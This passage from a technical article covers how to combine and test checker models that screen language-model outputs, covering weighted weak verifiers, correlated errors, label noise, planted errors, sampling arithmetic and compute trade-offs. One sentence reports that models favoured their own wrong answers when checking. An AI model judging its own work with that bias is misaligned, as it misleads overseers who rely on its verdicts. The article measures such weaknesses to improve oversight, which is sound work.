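At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests that the panel contained knowledge that voting could not extract. But with 15 models choosing among four options, some of the answers that only one model got right were probably lucky guesses. The comparison also put voting at a disadvantage because the panel included models with accuracies as low as 57.7%, yet the vote still did about ten points better than the average member. The models were also answering questions, not checking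 someone else's answers. The result is good evidence against giving every available model an equal vote, but weaker evidence against combining a few strong checkers.

### Weighting many weak checkers

The best evidence for large panels comes from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver then chose one answer for each question using 33 open models, some trained to score answers and others prompted as judges.

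| Way of choosing the answer | Right, average of four sets |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most frequent answer | 72.2% |
| Average the scores of ten leading trained scorers | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Always choose a right answer if there is one | 91.9% |

Plain averaging hardly improved on the first answer, so the weights matter. Weaver converts each score into an acceptance or a rejection, then uses the checker's error rates to decide how much that verdict counts. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

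(share of right answers the checker accepts) / (share of wrong answers it accepts)

Suppose a good checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while three poor checkers each accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the good checker accepts an answer and the others reject it, a majority vote rejects it by three to one. If the verdicts are instead weighted by each checker's reliability, the good checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 3 (90% divided by 30%), and each poor checker's rejection multiplies them by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). Together, the four verdicts multiply the odds by about 1.5, so the answer looks more likely to be right than it did before the checks.

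Learning such weights normally takes many labelled answers. Weaver estimates them mostly from how often the checkers agree. If *q* is the share of answers that are right, and two checkers accept shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the right answers and *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the wrong ones, then

share that both accept = *q* *r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *q*) *f*₁*f*₂

Each pair of checkers gives an equation like this, and the system looks for the rates that best fit all of them. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate *q* and set the cut-offs, although in one of the paper's comparisons the average rises from 84.5% with 1% labelled to 87.5% with 5%. The equation assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent. Two checkers that often make the same mistakes will agree more than independent ones would, and the system may rate both as accurate when they aren't.

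Weighting probably helped so much here and so little in Kohli's tests for several reasons. Weaver's best and worst checkers differed in quality by about 29 points, whereas Kohli's judges all had accuracies between 64% and 72%. When checkers are that similar, changing their weights makes little difference. Weaver also discards checkers that accept or reject nearly everything. In one comparison, this raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%, though most of the gain came from a single set of hard science questions.

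The task was also easier in that Weaver only had to rank a right answer above the wrong ones, and at least one of the 100 answers was right for 92% of the questions. Weaver had more trouble on competition problems where right answers were rare. These results do not show how well it would do in a pipeline that has one answer and must decide whether to release it.

Across all answers, right and wrong, the scores of Weaver's checkers had an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.04. Kohli's figure of 0.391 covers only errors, so the two results don't contradict each other. Two accurate checkers should give correlated scores, because both tend to score right answers higher than wrong ones, so the low average suggests that many of Weaver's 33 checkers contributed little. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added checkers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard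 examples.

Running 33 models on 100 answers takes too much computation for most pipelines. A model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a small fraction of the computation.

### Choosing checks that fail differently

If repeating a check adds little, an operator can instead add one that is likely to miss different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) traces this idea to N-version programming, a 1970s method in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their faults will not coincide.

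The gain from adding a second checker depends on how much its blind spot overlaps with the first's. In the earlier case, half the answers are right and the checker always accepts 10% of the errors. Suppose we add a much weaker checker of another kind, which always misses 40% of the errors. If the two blind spots are unrelated, only 4% of the errors escape both checkers, and the ceiling rises from 90.9% to 96.2%. The ceiling stays at 90.9% if the second blind spot contains all of the first.

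The easiest change is to use a checker from a different model family than the generator. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most when the two came from different families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own answers. A strong checker was more likely to accept wrong answers if they came from itself or another model in its family.

Using different model families helps much less among checkers than between checker and generator. In Kohli's panel, judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Turkmen and colleagues found a clearer difference, with underlying correlations of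 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 between them, but exploiting it reduced errors only slightly. Five strong models from four families had an error rate of 16.3% on medical questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A selection method that included weak models for variety did no better than the five most accurate. An operator should therefore first choose a checker unrelated to the generator, and expect less from adding a third or fourth family.

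Another source of evidence can correct an error that all the models share. If every checker names the previous holder of an office as the current one, an up-to-date document can expose the mistake, but another model probably will not. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Han recommends outside sources, as do Manrique and colleagues, but neither tested them. Kwon and colleagues' experiment with a missing passage shows that having the evidence helps, but not that adding a second source to an existing one does. A second source also has to be independent of the first.

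Programs and models make different kinds of errors because a program does not judge how plausible a statement sounds. The algebra checker described earlier cannot detect a false premise stated in words, but it can catch arithmetic errors. General models missed 36% of those on average in Sun and colleagues' tests. In the cardiology study, the researchers thought that a simple comparison of numbers and recommendation wording would have caught four of the five errors their model had accepted. Neither study measured how much the program and the model would catch together. Work on Anthropic's safety filter comes closer to a direct test of combining different checks. The errors of a probe reading the guarded model's activations overlapped less with a separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors overlapped with each other, and combining the probe with the classifier worked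 better than using either alone.

People may also be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate comes from labels drawn at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, not from real panels of ten, so it leaves out any habits that particular annotators share. The comparison also favours people because their own majority defined the right answer. The cardiology study offers more practical evidence. The internist caught errors that the checker had accepted, and a second model's objections helped show where to look.

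## Testing a pipeline before relying on it

The error rates in the earlier sections belong to particular generators, prompts and questions, and most of them would change in another setting. An operator therefore has to test a pipeline on the material it will handle. The test has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error, with rulings on borderline cases.
2. Collect the generator's own outputs for real or realistic requests, and run the checker on them.
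3. Have people label a sample of the flagged outputs and a sample of the accepted ones, without showing them the checker's verdicts.
4. Calculate precision, recall and the residual error rate, each with an interval.
5. Compare the result with no checking, and with spending the same computation on a better answer.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the source documents change.

### Errors in the labels

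Every figure in the test depends on the human labels, and some of those labels will be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a document with a statement, and its label records whether the document supports the statement.

Four language models judged every example, and at least one disagreed with the label in about 40% of cases. Three model judges then assessed the dissenting explanations for completeness, logical consistency and sound inference. If all three approved an explanation, the example went to human annotators. Two annotators examined each of the remaining 344 examples, which took about four minutes each, and at first they agreed on only 52.4%.

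After a second round, they concluded that 117 of the labels were wrong (6.7% of all the examples) and 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68, the models were wrong. One ambiguous case depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the document did not mention.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine checkers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, but MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth, behind OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models. MiniCheck had the highest score on the ambiguous examples, so part of its original advantage came from matching debatable labels.

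Seo and colleagues warn that the combined 16% does not apply to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. Their search also found bad labels only where a general language model disagreed with the label, which may have favoured general models over MiniCheck. Still, if one label in fifteen is wrong, a test cannot establish a residual error rate of 1%. Two people should label each item independently, and the operator should calculate the results with and without the items they cannot agree on.

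### Planted errors and real ones

Real errors take time to collect, so developers often plant errors in correct outputs instead. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares the two approaches for a system that answers questions by writing database queries. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. The rule-based checks withheld every planted error of the kind they were built for, and the checks that used a model withheld 70% to 90%. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the generator produced itself. The planted results also overstate how well the checks detect errors, because the system withheld between a third and two-fifths of the same answers before anyone had changed them.

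Planted errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on false statements planted in reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. One detector found all 20, but its false-reject rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false flags if the rate applies to whole reviews.

The mix of errors in a test also affects its results. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 planted errors, spread evenly over several categories. Because some categories may be more common in real papers, the paper suggests weighting the results by how often each occurs.

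Planted errors can quickly show whether a check works at all, but estimating its recall requires the generator's real mistakes. Another model's errors are not a safe substitute, especially if the generator also does the checking. In *Verification Mirage*, models favoured their own wrong answers even when they weren't told which answers were theirs.

### Labelling the answers that passed

An operator can estimate a checker's precision by labeling a sample of the outputs it flags. Recall and residual error also depend on the errors the checker accepted, which nobody looks for in normal operation. Labeling a random sample of accepted outputs would uncover such errors, but most of the labels would go to correct answers. The operator can find more errors with the same effort by running a second, different checker and taking extra samples from the outputs on which the two disagree.

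Suppose a pipeline flags 500 of 10,500 outputs and releases the other 10,000. Reviewers label a random sample of 100 flagged outputs and find 60 wrong. Precision is therefore about 60%, and about 300 of the flagged outputs are wrong. A second checker disputes 400 of the released outputs, and the reviewers label 200 of those and 200 of the undisputed ones.

| Released outputs | Number | Labelled | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
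|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second checker | 400 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 120 |
| Undisputed | 9,600 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 62 | 216 |

Dividing 62 by 400 gives an error rate of 15.5%, which is far too high. Disputed outputs make up half of the sample but only 4% of what the pipeline released. The operator has to weight each group by its real share:

residual error rate = 0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 1% = 2.2%

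The unweighted figure would also make the checker's recall look too low. With 216 errors among the released outputs, the checker caught 300 of 516 errors, or 58%. If there were 1,550 errors among the released outputs, recall would be only 16%. Labelling only the undisputed outputs would instead understate the residual error rate, putting it at 1%. The cardiology audit used the same kind of weighting.

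Most of the uncertainty comes from the two errors in the undisputed group. Two errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the residual error rate could be between about 1.3% and 4.6%. To narrow this range, the reviewers should label more undisputed outputs. The best division of a fixed number of labels is in proportion to

*N* √(*e*(1 − *e*))

where *N* is the size of a group and *e* its error rate, which a small pilot sample can estimate. Here that means about 64 disputed and 336 undisputed outputs. The disputed group still gets four times its proportional share of the labels. The equal split has a different advantage, since it found 62 errors for the developers to study, whereas 400 outputs chosen at random would contain about nine.

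### When the sample contains no errors

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample, the true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *e*, the chance that *n* independent items contain no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

| Items labelled, none wrong | Upper limit on the error rate |
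|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The rule applies to recall too. The *HalluPeer* detector missed none of 20 real errors, but it could still miss up to about 15% of such errors in the long run.

Random sampling becomes impractical for rare harms. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no harmful outputs 99% of the time. Even if the rate is ten times higher, the sample will contain none 90% of the time. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 labeled outputs with no harmful ones among them. At four minutes each, the labeling would take one person 20,000 hours, or about eleven years of work. A pipeline with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would fail this test 95% of the time, because the sample would contain at least one harmful output. To have a good chance of passing,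 a pipeline would need a true rate several times lower than the limit.

An operator can instead estimate how often people seek harmful help and what share of those attempts the pipeline misses. If one request in 10,000 is a harmful attempt and the pipeline misses at most 10% of them, at most one output in 100,000 will be harmful. By the 3/*n* rule, testing thirty attempts supports the 10% limit if the pipeline stops them all. But this requires the thirty to be a random sample of real attempts, which test attacks rarely are. Thirty rewordings of the same attack provide little more evidence than one, and a new kind of jailbreak could suddenly change the miss rate. Any claim about very rare harms therefore depends on assumptions about future attacks as well as on counts.

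### Two verdicts on each error

If the pipeline runs several checks, the operator also needs to know how often they miss the same errors. Running the checker twice on each known error, as described in the previous section, gives Han's measure of correlation, provided that the usual randomness in the checker's output is switched on. If *m*₁ is the share of all these verdicts that accept an error, and *m*₂ is the share of errors accepted both times, then

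correlation = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

Suppose that, of 200 errors, the checker accepts 30 both times, 60 once and 110 never. It accepts an error in 120 of 400 verdicts, so *m*₁ is 0.30 and *m*₂ is 30/200, or 0.15. The correlation is therefore 0.06/0.21, or 0.29. If the verdicts were independent, the checker would accept only about 18 errors both times.

The known errors have to come from human labels. If the operator collects them from the checker's own flags, the sample will leave out the errors the checker most reliably accepts, and the result will overstate the checker's performance. If the errors come from a weighted sample like the one above, the same weights apply here.

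An operator using two checkers can test whether their mistakes are related by comparing the share of errors that get past both with the product of the shares that get past each. If one checker accepts 30% of errors and the other accepts 20%, 6% should get past both if their mistakes are unrelated. If 15% get past both, the second checker adds much less protection than its 20% rate implies.

With a fixed number of verdicts, Han recommends testing many errors a few times each to estimate the correlation.

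### Spending the same computation on better answers

Checks use computation that could have gone into more attempts at the question. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses on competition mathematics, with a small Llama model as both generator and checker. They measured the computation as

cost = *S*(1 + *λV*)

where *S* is the number of solutions, *V* is the number of times the checker judges each one, and *λ* is the length of a check relative to a solution. In their main test, *λ* was 2 and *V* was 32, so one checked solution cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

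Choosing the solution with the best score matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but that comparison leaves out the computation used for checking. When both methods used the same small amount of total computation, voting did better. Checking needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Checking was more useful on hard problems, and voting stopped improving after about 128 solutions, so checking may still be worthwhile for an operator with a large computing budget.

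Accuracy figures for a pipeline that can decline to answer need a further adjustment. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline that rewrites an answer as separate steps, has language models judge the steps, and then certifies the answer or declines. On 100 graduate-level science questions, 56.3% of the generator's first answers were right, compared with 87.6% of the certified answers. But the pipeline certified only 35% of its attempts, and most sensible ways of keeping only the safest answers would also raise accuracy.

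The fairer comparison was with voting at the same coverage. The generator could answer each question eight times for about the same number of generated tokens. Voting was right on 82.9% of the 35 questions where those answers agreed most. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test does not show which method is better. The interval is wide partly because the 105 certified answers came from only 47 different questions. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole questions. Treating the answers as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was.

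They also found that many refusals did not come from the judges. In a separate run of 100 questions, 12 ended in technical errors. In 52 of the other 88, the pipeline failed to produce a valid set of steps and refused to answer before any judge saw the argument. A better judge would not have helped with those questions, so an operator should record the reason for every refusal.

### Testing again after a change

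Switching to a better generator can make the checker much less effective. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. These are older models, but nearly all of the 15 checkers tested showed the same pattern.

Suppose the old generator gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong and the new one gets 100 wrong. If the checks catch 68% of the old generator's wrong answers and 17% of the new one's, the pipeline would release 96 wrong answers before the upgrade and 83 after it. An operator who assumed that the checks still caught 68% would expect it to release only 32 after the upgrade.

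A checker may reject more right answers when the questions get harder, even if the models stay the same. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checker that rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. A pilot on easy questions would not reveal this problem.

Performance also varies by subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured two judges with Youden's *J*, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A judge that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows the results for one of the judges, Mistral Large.

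| Subject | *J* on answers from Gemma 3 12B | *J* on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

These differences matter when an operator uses a judge to estimate how accurate a generator is. The share of answers that the judge accepts is a biased estimate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Its remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on a human-labelled set and correct for them:

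share of answers that are right = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / *J*

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 70% of all answers, the accuracy corrected for its errors is (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 67%. The correction fails if the error rates were measured on a different generator's answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. A method that relied mainly on human labels for each generator ranked the two correctly, although it overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

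If only the checker changes, the operator can test the new checker on the outputs already labelled. A new generator makes new errors, so the operator needs to label a new set of outputs. For detectors with adjustable settings, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning the settings on one dataset and testing the detector on another.

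### What a published claim should contain

A claim that a pipeline "catches 95% of errors" is impossible to assess without the figures behind it. Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use model judges, which includes the judge's error rates, the design of the labelled set and what the intervals cover. For a whole pipeline, a reader needs:

- the definition of an error, and how often the labellers disagreed
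- the versions of the generator, checker and prompts, and the source of the test outputs, including whether the errors were real or planted
- the number of outputs flagged, released and lost to technical failures
- the number of outputs labelled in each group, and how the operator chose them
- precision, recall and the share of right outputs rejected, with 95% intervals
- the error rate without checks and the residual error rate with them, or the 3/*n* limit if the sample contained no errors
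- the result of spending the same computation on more attempts, at the same coverage
- the share of errors that all the checks miss together
- separate results for each important subject and group of users.

The main figures for the invented pipeline with 10,500 outputs would be based on 500 labels. Precision would be 60% (50% to 70%), recall would be 58% (roughly 40% to 70%), and the error rate would be 4.9% without checks and 2.2% (1.3% to 4.6%) with them.
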